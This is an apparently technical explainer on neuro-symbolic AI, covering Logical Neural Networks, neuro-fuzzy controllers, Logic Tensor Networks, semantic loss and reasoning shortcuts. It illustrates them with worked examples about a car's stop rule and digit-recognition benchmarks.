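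The network alternates the two passes until the bounds settle. Each neuron keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found so far, so its bounds can only tighten. Riegel and colleagues prove that for propositional logic this process comes arbitrarily close to its final values in a finite number of steps. They expect no such guarantee for full first-order logic, because new objects can keep appearing.

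They also prove that, in a variant of the network without weights, if the starting bounds are consistent, the final bounds contain every probability compatible with the starting ones. In this variant, the lower bound of an "or" is the largest of its inputs' lower bounds, and its upper bound is the sum of their upper bounds, capped at 1. With a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, "stop" gets the bounds [0.9, 1]. These bounds include the earlier answer of 0.92 but, unlike that answer, don't depend on the two events being independent.

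### Holding a gate to its truth table

Nothing so far prevents training from breaking the stop gate. Suppose gradient descent lowers the pedestrian's weight from 1.5 to 0.5. With no red light and a pedestrian in full view, the output is −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, which counts as false, so the neuron no longer computes an "or" even though it is still labeled as one. Raising β from 1.4 to 2.6 with both weights at 1.5 also breaks the gate, by turning it into an "and".

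To prevent this, Riegel and colleagues impose two conditions on every "or" neuron, numbered (6) and (7) in their paper:

`(6)  1 − β + α·wᵢ ≥ α   for every input i`
`(7)  1 − β + (1 − α)·(w₁ + … + wₙ) ≤ 1 − α`

Condition (6) requires the output to be true when input i is only just true and all the others are 0. Its left side is the gate's total in that case. Condition (7) requires the output to be false when every input is as high as it can be while still counting as false. Similar conditions cover "and" and "if". Because the conditions are linear in the weights and β, standard constrained optimisation methods can train the network without violating them.

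The stop gate satisfies both conditions. A red light at 0.8 with no pedestrian gives −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8, which barely counts as true. With both inputs at 0.2, the output is −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, which barely counts as false. Both conditions are at their limits, so the weights can't change at β = 1.4. A larger β allows a wider range of weights. At β = 2, for example, weights of 3.5 and 2.5 are allowed, so the red light counts for more than the pedestrian and the gate still works as an "or".

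The conditions cover only inputs that are clearly true or clearly false. If both inputs to the original stop gate are 0.5, the sum is 1.1 and the output is 1, so two undecided inputs produce a fully true output. The conditions don't cover downward inference either. If the car did not have to stop, classical logic implies that there was no red light. But the gate outputs 0 for any weighted sum up to 0.4, so the downward pass can only give red_light an upper bound of 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27, which is above the 0.2 limit for false. Riegel and colleagues list classically incorrect bounds in downward inference among the faults of this design. The conditions also have no effect on what makes red_light true, which depends on the network that reads the image.

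### The price of a fixed truth table

Under these conditions, no weight can reach zero. If wᵢ were 0, condition (6) would require β to be at most 1 − α. Condition (7) requires β to be at least α, since the weights can't be negative, and both can't hold when α is above one half. This makes sense, because an input with no weight can never make the "or" true by itself. With α = 0.8 and two inputs, the lowest weight either input can have is 1.5, the value in the stop gate.

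This is a problem if a rule contains a mistake. Suppose someone has written that the car must stop for a pedestrian, a red light or a billboard. Training cannot remove the billboard by taking its weight to zero, because the conditions require that a billboard alone stop the car. They also limit how unequal the weights can be. For two inputs and α = 0.8, one input's weight is always less than three times the other's, however large β is.

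The threshold has a price too. Let w be the smallest weight of an "or" with n inputs. Then

`n(1 − α)w ≤ β − α < β + α − 1 ≤ αw`

The first step follows from (7), because the total weight is at least n times w. The second holds because α is above one half, and the last is (6) rearranged. Dividing both ends by w gives n(1 − α) < α, so α must be greater than n/(n + 1). For two inputs the threshold must be above 2/3, and for ten it must be above 10/11, or about 0.91. The gate has to respond to one true input but not to ten slightly raised false ones, so a gate with more conditions needs inputs closer to 0 and 1 for the guarantee to apply. A camera network's value of 0.88 for a red light counts as true in the stop gate but as undecided in a gate with ten conditions.

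Riegel and colleagues first consider relaxing the conditions with slack variables, extra numbers that let a gate violate (6) as a weight approaches zero. The loss penalizes their use. Riegel and colleagues consider this a poor solution because slack variables make the network harder to interpret and encourage overfitting.

### A curve that moves with the weights

Their preferred solution is the tailored activation function, which leaves the weights free and changes the curve f instead. For an "or", let s be the weighted sum of the inputs. The output is 0 when s is 0, and 1 when s equals the total of all the weights. Two points in between set the limits of false and true:

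- The output is 1 − α when s = (1 − α) times the total weight, which is the sum when every input is just false.
- The output is α when s = α times the largest weight, which is the sum when only the heaviest input is true, and only just.

Straight lines connect the four points, which move whenever a weight changes, so each neuron has its own curve. β drops out of the calculation. When α is below 1, the slope is positive almost everywhere, whereas the fixed curve has zero slope where it cuts values off at 0 or 1.

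The table shows the stop gate (α = 0.8) under the fixed curve (β = 1.4) and the tailored curve, first with the gate as designed and then with the pedestrian's weight cut to 0.5.

| Red light, pedestrian | Weights 1.5 and 1.5, fixed curve | Weights 1.5 and 0.5, fixed curve | Weights 1.5 and 0.5, tailored curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| 0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
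| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the pedestrian's weight falls to zero, the tailored curve becomes a straight line and the output equals the red light's value. The billboard could therefore be dropped from its rule without affecting the other conditions.

But the tailored gate does not always act as an "or". In the second row, a pedestrian in full view gives 0.275, which is neither true nor false but closer to false. Riegel and colleagues write in the main text that the function guarantees classical results for classical inputs, but they qualify this in an appendix, where the truth table holds exactly when the weights are equal. When the weights are unequal, the designer has to either let a lightly weighted input depart from the table or tie the limit of true to the smallest weight, which would give very light conditions too much influence. They chose to let the input depart from the table,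 and they call this desirable because it is what people expect a low weight to mean.

An input that is fully true makes the output true by itself only if its weight is at least α times the largest weight. In the stop gate, this means the pedestrian's weight must be at least 1.2. The fixed curve with β = 1.4 has the same limit, so once training can lower the weight, the tailored curve is no better at ensuring that a pedestrian alone makes the output true. The tailored curve does guarantee that the output is false when all inputs are false, and true when the heaviest one is true. With two inputs, training can turn the "or" into a copy of its heavier input, but never into an "and". With more inputs, the gate can resemble the extracted KBANN rules. If one condition has a weight of 1.5 and three others have 0.5 each, the output is true when the heavy condition holds or when all three light ones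 do.

The tailored function still needs a lower bound on α. The curve can only rise if the limit of false comes before the limit of true, and for equal weights this again requires α to be above n/(n + 1). Riegel and colleagues set one threshold for the whole network, based on its largest connective. Within the allowed range, they choose α according to how much they trust the rules. At α = 1, the curve is flat for true inputs, which keeps the rules fixed and might suit regulated settings. Near the minimum α, gradients are large and training quickly reweights the rules, which is better for machine-generated rules that may be wrong.

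Downward inference needed a separate fix. If an "and" is false and one of its inputs is true, the other input should be false. But running the tailored curve backwards pulls both inputs down to zero, contradicting the true one. Riegel and colleagues therefore calculate a second bound from a logical formula and use the looser of the two.

A reader can tell from a trained LNN gate's weights whether it is still an "or". If the network was trained under conditions (6) and (7), the gate is still an "or" for clear inputs. If the network used the tailored function, the reader has to compare each weight with the largest. Comparing weights is much less work than extracting rules from KBANN, but it is still necessary, and a formula printed without its weights could mislead.

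### Reasoning tests on Logical Neural Networks

Riegel and colleagues tested LNN reasoning on two standard benchmarks. One, the Lehigh University Benchmark (LUBM), is an artificial database about a university, with 14 queries and a set of rules about staff, students and courses. They generated one university with 102,707 facts and translated the rules into a network of 257 nodes. The bounds settled after three rounds of upward and downward inference. The LNN found every correct answer and gave no wrong ones. They also tested three conventional reasoning programs. Stardog did equally well, while Virtuoso and Blazegraph gave no wrong answers but found on average 72% and 78% of the correct ones.

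In another experiment, they inserted incorrect rules into the network. These rules produced contradictions between bounds, which the LNN used to locate the nodes responsible and reduce their weight in later inference. An ordinary classifier provides no comparable way to locate its faults.

The other benchmark was TPTP, a library of more than 22,000 problems for programs that prove theorems. Riegel and colleagues took the 937 first-order problems on common-sense reasoning and removed those with functions or an equality sign, which LNNs did not support, leaving only 25. The network proved all 25 within seconds, but they make up about 3% of the common-sense problems and roughly 0.1% of the library.

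These tests show that a network of such gates can reason correctly with rules as people wrote them. They don't show whether the gates still work as logical connectives after long training on noisy data, when they would be most likely to fail. The paper's main experiment with learned weights is a small puzzle about smokers and their friends. The reported weights all stayed between 0.96 and 1, which is too little change to test the gates seriously.

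### Labels that slide along a scale

Engineers met a similar problem in fuzzy controllers, which use rules such as "if the speed is low, brake gently". Here "low" is a fuzzy set, a curve that assigns a truth value to every speed. Nürnberger, Nauck and Kruse explain in *Neuro-Fuzzy Control Based on the NEFCON-Model Under MATLAB/SIMULINK* that a first version of such a controller is usually quick to write, but tuning it by trial and error takes much longer. Neuro-fuzzy systems therefore tune the controller with learning methods from neural networks.

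Suppose the curves for low, medium and high speed peak at 20, 50 and 80 km/h, and in test drives the car brakes too hard at 55 km/h. Training could reduce the error by moving the "low" curve to the right, so that the rule for gentle braking applies at that speed. After enough small steps, "low" might peak at 55 km/h, a higher speed than "medium". The car may drive better, and the connectives and wording of every rule are unchanged, but a person who reads "if the speed is low" will now picture a slower car than the rule describes.

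Designers can prevent this by rejecting any update that would move one peak past the next. According to the overview article *Fuzzy neural network*, most approaches require that learning be constrained to preserve the fuzzy system's semantic properties, and that people be able to read the system as a set of fuzzy rules before, during and after training. Deciding which properties matter is harder. *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables* criticises as rather shallow the usual view that a label fits if its curve has the right shape, order and overlap. It proposes stating the relations between labels explicitly, so that "low is below medium" becomes a formal condition that someone can check.

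Some systems train a weight for each rule instead of the curves that define its words, but this can also change what those words mean in effect. Suppose a rule concludes "brake hard", defined as 80% of full force. If the controller multiplies conclusions by the rule's weight, and that weight has fallen to 0.5, the rule brakes at 40% even though it still contains the word "hard". In *Adaptive Rule Weights in Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, Nauck (2000) recommends changing the fuzzy sets directly rather than using rule weights. The change then at least appears in the curve that defines the word.

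These precautions do not guarantee interpretability. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017), a critical review of the field, warns that fuzzy systems extracted automatically from data easily lose their interpretability, one of the main reasons for using them. An ordering constraint controls only how the labels relate to each other. If training moves all three curves up by 60 km/h, "low" is still below "medium" and "medium" below "high", but the controller now treats 80 km/h as a low speed. To prevent this, the designer also has to tie the labels to actual speeds, for instance by limiting how far each peak may move from where a person put it.

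## Rules used as a penalty during training

When a rule serves only as a penalty in the loss, the finished network can run without it. One half of the stop program, written for this purpose, is

`red_light(x) → stop(x)`

where the arrow means "if ... then". The network has one output for red_light and another for stop, and nothing connects the two except the weights they share. Gradient descent can alter both of the predicates that the rule relates, and there is more than one way to make them agree.

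### Logic Tensor Networks

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, gave every symbol of first-order logic a numerical counterpart. A constant, which is the name of a particular thing such as ann, becomes a vector, a list of numbers describing that thing. The numbers can be data, such as the pixels of an image, or training can find them, in which case the vector is an embedding. A predicate becomes a neural network that takes one vector, or several joined end to end, and returns a truth value. In the 2016 version this network is

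`P(v) = σ(uᵀ tanh(vᵀWv + Vv + B))`

Each predicate has its own weights W, V, B and u. W is used to compute weighted sums of the products of pairs of numbers in v, V is used to compute weighted sums of the individual numbers, and B shifts the results. The function tanh squeezes these into a fixed range, u combines them into one total, and the S-shaped function σ turns the total into a value between 0 and 1.

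The logical connectives are fixed arithmetic operations with no weights. "Not a" is 1 − a, and the 2016 experiment computed "or" by adding the truth values and capping the sum at 1. The rule that smoking spreads between friends becomes "x does not smoke, or x and y are not friends, or y smokes". If the networks give 0.9 for "x smokes", 0.8 for "x and y are friends" and 0.3 for "y smokes", the rule has a truth value of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 for this pair.

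"For all" has to combine such values over every pair. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez took the harmonic mean. Later versions use

`1 − (average of (1 − xᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)`

where xᵢ is the truth value in case i and the designer chooses p. Suppose a rule holds fully in 99 cases out of 100 and fails completely in one. With p = 1 its truth value is 0.99, with p = 2 it is 0.9, and as p grows it approaches the minimum, 0. "There is" uses a mirrored formula that approaches the maximum.

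In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) explain why "for all" trains badly when it is computed as the minimum, as a logician would expect it to be. Only the case with the lowest truth value gets a gradient, and that case may be a genuine exception, such as a raven painted red when the rule is that all ravens are black. Extending the capped-sum logic to n cases is worse still, because the gradient is nonzero for only one in n! of the possible inputs, which is less than one in three million for ten cases.

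The 2016 loss adds up how far each rule's truth value lies outside the interval the designer set for it. If the friends rule should be fully true, the pair above contributes 0.4. Later versions combine the truth values of all the rules into one degree of satisfaction and maximise that. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) uses this form, with loan applications as constants and a network for the predicate "approved". *LTNtorch* (2024), a paper on one software version, points out that gradients reach every sub-expression of a formula. Training can therefore make the friends rule truer by changing who counts as a smoker, who counts as a friend, or the vectors that describe the people.

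### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, keep the classical truth table and treat the network's outputs as probabilities. Imagine drawing "true" or "false" at random for each output, independently and with the probability that the network gives it. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the drawn values satisfy the rule:

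`loss = −log (sum, over all assignments that satisfy the rule, of their probabilities)`

Suppose the rule is "if there is a red light, then stop", and the network gives a probability of 0.6 for a red light and 0.1 for stop. Three of the four assignments satisfy the rule: no red light and no stop (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36), no red light but stop (0.04), and both (0.06). Their probabilities add up to 0.46, so the loss is −log 0.46, or about 0.78.

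Xu and colleagues prove that the semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets a list of conditions they consider natural. One condition is that making a rule stricter never lowers the loss. Another is that a rule consisting of a single predicate has the same loss as an ordinary training label, which makes a label the simplest kind of rule. In training, they multiply the semantic loss by a weight and add it to the usual loss.

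The main test of the semantic loss used the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones reached 98.4% accuracy with the semantic loss and 78.5% without it. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 86.7% and 69.5%. With all the labels available, the rule made almost no difference. The rule may explain only part of the gain. An older penalty that rewards confident predictions reached 96.3% on MNIST with the same 100 labels, and a network can satisfy "exactly one class" by being confident about the wrong class. The labelled examples, which covered every class, kept the classes matched to the right digits.

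### Which way the gradient pushes

A rule of the form "if A then B" fails when A is true and B is false. Training can repair this by raising the value of B, which corresponds to modus ponens (inferring B from A), or by lowering the value of A, which corresponds to modus tollens (inferring "not A" from "not B"). Unlike a label, the rule doesn't specify which output to change, so the change depends on the arithmetic used to compute the connective.

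Let a and b be the truth values of A and B. A common fuzzy formula for the rule is the Reichenbach implication, 1 − a + ab. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 it gives 0.46, the same as the probability above, and it always matches the probability when the two predicates are independent. The slope is b − 1 = −0.9 in a and a = +0.6 in b, so training lowers a more strongly than it raises b. In the driving example, training pushes the network harder to stop detecting the red light than to stop the car. Taking the logarithm, as the semantic loss does, divides both slopes by 0.46 and leaves their ratio unchanged.

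The imbalance grows as training continues. If very small gradient steps acted directly on the two truth values, a² − (1 − b)² would stay constant. Starting from a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, A would fall to 0 while B rose only to 0.33. This would fully satisfy the rule but leave the output for "stop" below one half. Whether A falls to 0 or B rises to 1 depends on whether a + b starts below or above 1. Real training changes weights, which affect many images at once, so the path will differ, but the initial push is the same.

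Van Krieken and colleagues worked out these slopes for a large family of fuzzy operators. The table shows six of their formulas applied to the same case.

| Formula for "if A then B" | Truth value | Slope in a | Slope in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach: 1 − a + ab | 0.46 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Kleene-Dienes: max(1 − a, b) | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| Yager, p = 2: √((1 − a)² + b²), at most 1 | 0.41 | −0.97 | 0.24 |
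| Łukasiewicz: min(1 − a + b, 1) | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Gödel: 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goguen: 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | 0.17 | −0.28 | 1.67 |

The formulas in the top three rows mainly lower A here, and would mainly raise B if a + b were above 1. Łukasiewicz changes both equally, which van Krieken and colleagues describe as distrusting both observations. Gödel only raises B. They consider it a poor choice in practice because at a = 0.1 and b = 0 it pushes B up even though the network rates both as unlikely. Goguen has a similar fault. Its slope in b is 1/a, so among cases that violate the rule, it pushes B up hardest when A is least likely.

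Lowering A is often the right correction. Van Krieken and colleagues use the example rule that all ravens are black. Most things are neither ravens nor black, so if a network detects a raven that isn't black, it has most likely mistaken something else for a raven. The Reichenbach formula also produces the correction a person would make when the network is confident that the condition holds. In another of their examples, the rule is that parts of chairs are cushions or armrests. A network is 90% sure that one object is a chair and 95% sure that a second object is part of it, but only 50% sure that the second object is a cushion and 10% sure that it is an armrest. The largest slope by far is the one that raises "cushion".

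When a and b are both close to 0, the Reichenbach rule already holds, yet its slope is close to −1 in a and close to 0 in b. Most street scenes contain no red light and give no reason to stop, so each one pushes the red_light output down a little, and these pushes add up. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020), another paper by the same three researchers, calls this the corner problem. It proposes the sigmoidal implication, which passes the formula through an S-shaped curve and rescales it so that it still agrees with classical logic when a and b are each 0 or 1. This makes the slopes small in all four of these corners, so cases that are already settled contribute little. However, the correction is also small at a = 1 and b = 0, where the network is certain of both values and breaks the rule completely.

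In their experiments, the largest improvements over training on labels alone came from non-standard combinations of operators that no longer obey the usual logical laws. This makes the rules harder to interpret, because a rule's text looks the same whichever formulas the designer picks for "and", "or" and "if", and the formulas that train the network best may not match the standard logical meanings of those words.

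### Satisfaction without content

A rule whose condition is never met is always satisfied. In classical logic, "all unicorns are purple" is true because there are no unicorns. The same holds for the fuzzy formulas in the table, which all give 1 when a = 0, whatever b is. A network that never detects a red light therefore satisfies "if there is a red light, stop", and a penalty based on this rule alone treats it the same as a network that detects red lights and stops. Van Krieken opens his thesis with a fable on this theme, in which a machine correctly recognizes a white raven and its teachers, who believe that all ravens are black, tell it that the bird is not a raven.

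Van Krieken and colleagues show how little a rule's satisfaction score indicates about the evidence behind it. In their example, two networks' data both include one raven that isn't black. The first network's data also include a thousand black ravens, while the second's include a thousand objects that are neither ravens nor black. "All ravens are black" has the same truth value for both, although only the first network has much evidence about ravens.

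Labels are the simplest protection. If a person has marked the red lights in some images, pushing the red_light output to 0 on those images raises the ordinary loss. Another option is to apply the rule only where its condition holds. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020), a fuller account of the method than the earlier paper of the same title, added guarded quantifiers for this purpose. In its example, a rule about child prodigies covers only people under ten. Training cannot change a recorded age, so the network cannot satisfy the rule by making that condition false. This works when the data supplies the condition, but the network has to learn red_light.

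### A test with a hidden digit

Takemura and Inoue measured this escape route in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (July 2026). They trained classifiers on digit images with every label for 6 removed. The missing information had to come from the rule that if an image rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, the original is a 6. They compared several systems, training each on 10,000 examples and averaging the results over ten runs. The table's third column gives the share of test sixes that the network did not call a 9 after rotation, and the last column gives the share that it recognised as sixes.

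| System | Overall accuracy | Rotated 6 not called 9 | 6 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0% |
| NeurASP | 87.6% | 98.8% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Matrix method (Takemura and Inoue) | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

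Without the rule, the network classified about two thirds of the rotated sixes as nines, and the rule has an effect only when it does so. Training with either penalty eliminated almost all of these classifications. This satisfied the rule, but the network learned little or nothing about sixes, and overall accuracy fell by 12 points with the semantic loss and 28 with Logic Tensor Networks.

The slopes help to explain this. No labelled image is a 6, so training on the labels drives b, the output for 6, towards 0 on every image. The sum a + b is then below 1 for almost any a, and whenever it is, both the Reichenbach formula and the semantic loss push harder to lower the output for 9 than to raise the output for 6.

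Takemura and Inoue write the whole program as a matrix in which each network output corresponds to exactly one atom, a statement that is true or false. They turn a rule "if A then B" into a rule that derives an extra atom z, standing for a violation, from "A and not B". The loss penalises any value of z above 0. When A and B are each simply true or false, z is 1 if A is true and B is false, and 0 otherwise. When they have values a and b between 0 and 1, z is the amount by which a exceeds b, or 0 if it doesn't. For example, if a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the violation is 0.5.

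Takemura and Inoue attribute the improvement to the one-to-one matching of outputs and atoms. They argue that this forces the network to commit to an answer, whereas under the semantic loss it can spread probability from 9 over all the other digits. The formula for z alone doesn't require commitment, because a = b = 0.5 also gives no violation. But it pulls A and B equally hard, like the Łukasiewicz row in the earlier table, and this may account for part of the gain. NeurASP also matches outputs to atoms one to one but recognised no sixes, so they conclude that the matching is not enough without a continuous way of evaluating the rules.

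The remedy is also partial, because the network still failed to recognise 77.7% of the rotated sixes as nines. Training had therefore used the escape route to some extent even while the network learned the digit. DeepStochLog, which builds its programs from probabilistic grammars, did better on this task. When Takemura and Inoue hid the 9 instead, the matrix method recognised 65.6% of the nines and DeepStochLog 96.2%. On USPS, a second collection of handwritten digits, the matrix method recognised 42.4% of hidden sixes and 19.4% of hidden nines, against 56.6% and 10.7% for DeepStochLog. Logic Tensor Networks and the semantic loss never exceeded 8% on any of the four tests. These results cover only single digits and propositional rules, and Takemura and Inoue say that harder domains remain to be tried.

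Vacuous satisfaction is not limited to penalties, since DeepProbLog and NeurASP failed here even though both can keep their rules after training. It is one of several shortcuts, and others swap or merge concepts while every rule's condition is met.

### Smokers and friends

A small puzzle from Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) shows how the same weakness affects the scores people read after training. It has 14 people in two groups, with facts about who smokes, who has cancer and who is friends with whom. The rules include "smoking causes cancer", "friendship is mutual", "everyone has a friend" and "friends of smokers smoke". Some of the rules contradict the facts, so no assignment can satisfy them all. The system was trained to find the best compromise using only these facts and rules.

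In the first group, which has eight members, the rule "friends of smokers smoke" ended with a truth value of 96%, even though two of the recorded friendships are between a smoker and a non-smoker. Riegel and colleagues, the IBM team that designed Logical Neural Networks, later ran the same problem on their own system and compared their results with the published ones. After training, the rule had a lower bound of about 65% and an upper bound of 100% in their network. They interpreted the 96% as a failure to account for evidence against the rule, and said their network had reduced the lower bound until no contradiction remained.

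The 96% score makes the rule look more secure than it is. Eight people make 64 ordered pairs, and the rule holds in 62 of them, or 97%. But in 58 of those it holds only because its condition is not met: the first person doesn't smoke, or the facts list no friendship between the two. The condition is met in only six pairs, and the rule fails in two of them. Similarly, "Smoking causes cancer" scored 77%, and six of the eight people comply with it, but four of those six don't smoke. Of the four smokers, two have cancer.

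The comparison between the two systems is less clear than Riegel and colleagues present it. For "for all", their network takes the minimum over cases, while Serafini and d'Avila Garcez used the harmonic mean. If 62 pairs had a truth value of 1 and the other two had 0.43, the same truth values would give a harmonic mean of 96% and a minimum of 43%. An interval from 65% to 100% also leaves open that the rule holds completely, so it does not mean the rule is 65% true. The Logical Neural Network did have the advantage of recording the conflict explicitly, as a lower bound above an upper bound. Riegel and colleagues could therefore count two such contradictions for this rule before training removed them.

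The rule "everyone has a friend" scored 100% in both systems, but in the 2016 version of Logic Tensor Networks this score does not guarantee that everyone has a friend in the data. That version replaces "there is a friend" with a learned function that returns the vector of a typical friend, and that vector need not belong to anyone in the data.

### What can still be inspected

Because every predicate has an output, an engineer can query the trained system for the truth value of any formula built from its predicates, including formulas not used in training. For example, an engineer can run a network on 10,000 new street scenes and compute how well it satisfies "if there is a red light, stop". Reporting both how often the condition holds and how often the conclusion holds when it does is more informative than reporting a single score. Takemura and Inoue detected the shortcut by reporting the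 parts of their rule separately.

The result applies to the scenes in the sample. Van Krieken and colleagues note that computing "for all" on a batch of examples gives up soundness, since another batch can give a different truth value. A high score also doesn't show that a statement follows from the rules. Suppose a system is trained only on the rule that a scene contains a pedestrian or a red light. Training might satisfy the rule with the red light, and the query "is there a red light?" would then return a high value, although a pedestrian would have satisfied the rule equally well. Badreddine and colleagues therefore propose a test by refutation, which searches for weights and vectors that satisfy all the rules but make the statement false. They show that this captures logical consequence better than querying the trained system. The test doesn't show how the network reached a decision.

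After training, the network makes its predictions without the rules, unless the designer adds a step that applies them to the outputs. Marra and colleagues describe the semantic loss and similar penalties as collapsing symbolic knowledge into the training objective, and contrast them with systems in which a person can trace a prediction back to its symbols and correct it there. Suppose the trained network gives 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for stop, and the car drives on. The Reichenbach formula gives the rule "red light implies stop" a truth value of 0.28, so an engineer can see that the network broke it. But changing the 0.9 to 1 would not stop the car, because the network does not compute "stop" from its output for the red light.

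## Whether learned symbols refer to what their names say

DeepProbLog keeps the stop rule fixed, but what the rule's two predicates refer to depends on a network that usually learns only from the labels "stop" and "go". Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of networks that reach the right label through the wrong predicates in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They found the problem hard to deal with and thought it cast doubt on how far people can trust or interpret existing systems.

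### Learning predicates from decisions alone

Let p be the network's probability that a scene contains a pedestrian, and r its probability that the scene contains a red light. DeepProbLog treats the two as independent here, and the car may go only if both are absent, so

`P(stop) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)`

With more predicates, there can be too many combinations of values to add up one by one, so DeepProbLog compiles the program into a circuit of sums and products that computes shared parts only once.

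The field's standard example is digit addition, which *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) writes in essentially this form:

`addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z is N1 + N2.`

X and Y are images of handwritten digits. A network supplies the predicate digit, and the only label is the sum Z. For a pair labelled 9, the system adds up the probabilities of the ten digit combinations that sum to 9, from (0, 9) to (9, 0).

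The loss is minus the logarithm of the label's probability. For a "go" label this is −log(1 − p) − log(1 − r), where p and r are the predicted probabilities of a pedestrian and a red light. This is the same as the loss for two concept labels, "no pedestrian" and "no red light". A "stop" label is much less informative. The derivative of P(stop) is 1 − r with respect to p and 1 − p with respect to r, so training pushes the larger output up more strongly.

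Suppose an untrained network gives p = 0.4 and r = 0.6 for a scene with a pedestrian and no red light. If very small gradient steps acted directly on these two outputs, r would reach 1 when p had risen only to 0.55. P(stop) would then be 1 and the loss 0, so training on this image would no longer change either output. The decision is right, but the network assigns probability 1 to a red light that isn't there. In real training the weights also have to fit other images, which may or may not correct the mistake.

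A network can reach the best possible loss while learning unintended concepts, as Marconato and Teso (2023) showed in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. Ordinary gradient descent has no mechanism for leaving such an optimum, according to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), which gives the example of a network that classifies every pair of digits with a sum of 10 as an 8 and a 2. The sums are all correct, although the network has not learned to tell the digits apart.

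### Counting the unintended meanings

To define the problem exactly, let g be the true combination of predicate values in a scene. A remapping α assigns to each possible g the combination that the network outputs for it, and the rule β assigns a label to each combination. The remapping is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the intended one, α(g) = g, for at least one g, and if

`β(α(g)) = β(g)   for every g that occurs in the training data`

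The driving example has four combinations, written (pedestrian, red light), so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible remappings. Suppose all four combinations occur in training. Only (0, 0) is labeled "go", so it must map to itself. The other three are labeled "stop", so each can map to any of the three. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings that keep every decision correct, of which 26 are unintended. The table shows three of them.

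| True scene | Intended | Swapped | Always a red light | Always both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Pedestrian only | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Red light only | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

More images of the same kind can't help, because every column gives the right decision for every scene. Marconato and colleagues explain in their 2026 overview that, in general, a label shared by M combinations multiplies the count by M to the power M. For example, ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so this sum alone multiplies the count by ten billion if the network processes both images together.

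The number of possible remappings falls sharply if the network for each predicate receives only its own object as input. Suppose one network receives only the part of the picture where people might be, and another receives only the traffic light. The pedestrian output can then depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and the red-light output only on the light. Scenes with neither a pedestrian nor a red light force each output to be 0 when its object is absent. A scene with only a pedestrian must produce "stop", and the red-light output is 0 there, so the pedestrian output has to be 1. The same argument fixes the red-light output, so only the intended remapping remains.

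Whether a learned symbol refers to what its name says depends on the training data. Suppose a self-driving car has a rule to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If pedestrians appeared only at red lights in the training data, the pedestrian output could be 0 in every scene without causing a wrong decision during training. The car would then fail to stop for a pedestrian who crosses when the light is green.

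Processing digits separately does not eliminate shortcuts for every rule. If the label indicates whether two binary digits differ, a network that processes both digits together has 15 possible shortcuts. Processing them separately leaves one, which is to classify every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

### When the rule changes

A network with swapped predicates drives as well as one with the intended predicates as long as the rule stays the same. Marconato and colleagues say that shortcuts don't matter to someone who only wants accurate decisions that comply with the rules. Shortcuts become a problem when someone uses the predicates for another purpose.

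An ambulance on an emergency call may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians, so its program keeps only the pedestrian rule during emergencies. The table compares two networks on a scene with a pedestrian and no red light.

| Network | p | r | P(stop), ordinary rule | P(stop), emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended predicates | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Swapped predicates | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

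The ambulance with swapped predicates almost certainly drives on, even though the emergency rule is correct and the system applies it correctly. The designers could not have foreseen this from the system's record as an ordinary car.

Formal verification has the same weakness. A verifier can prove that the car stops whenever the pedestrian predicate is true, but the proof is also valid for the swapped network, where it guarantees only that the car stops at red lights. Later training can also spread the error. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that has confused pedestrians with red lights and then has to learn about stop signs. It may merge the new concept with the corrupted one.

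In a reinforcement learning example from their overview, an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it goes through a door. The agent can swap the two concepts without losing any reward in that game, but the confusion would do harm in a new game where only the gem matters.

Some shortcuts are easier to repair than others. If a network has swapped two predicates, a person who notices can exchange their names. But if it outputs "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, renaming can't separate them, because the output doesn't distinguish one from the other.

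### Three images and no sum

Shortcuts become more likely when the labels carry less information. Marra and colleagues describe a version of digit addition in which the sum is not given as a label. The system receives three images and must predict digits for them so that the first two add up to the third. A network that classifies every image as 0 satisfies this constraint, because 0 + 0 = 0.

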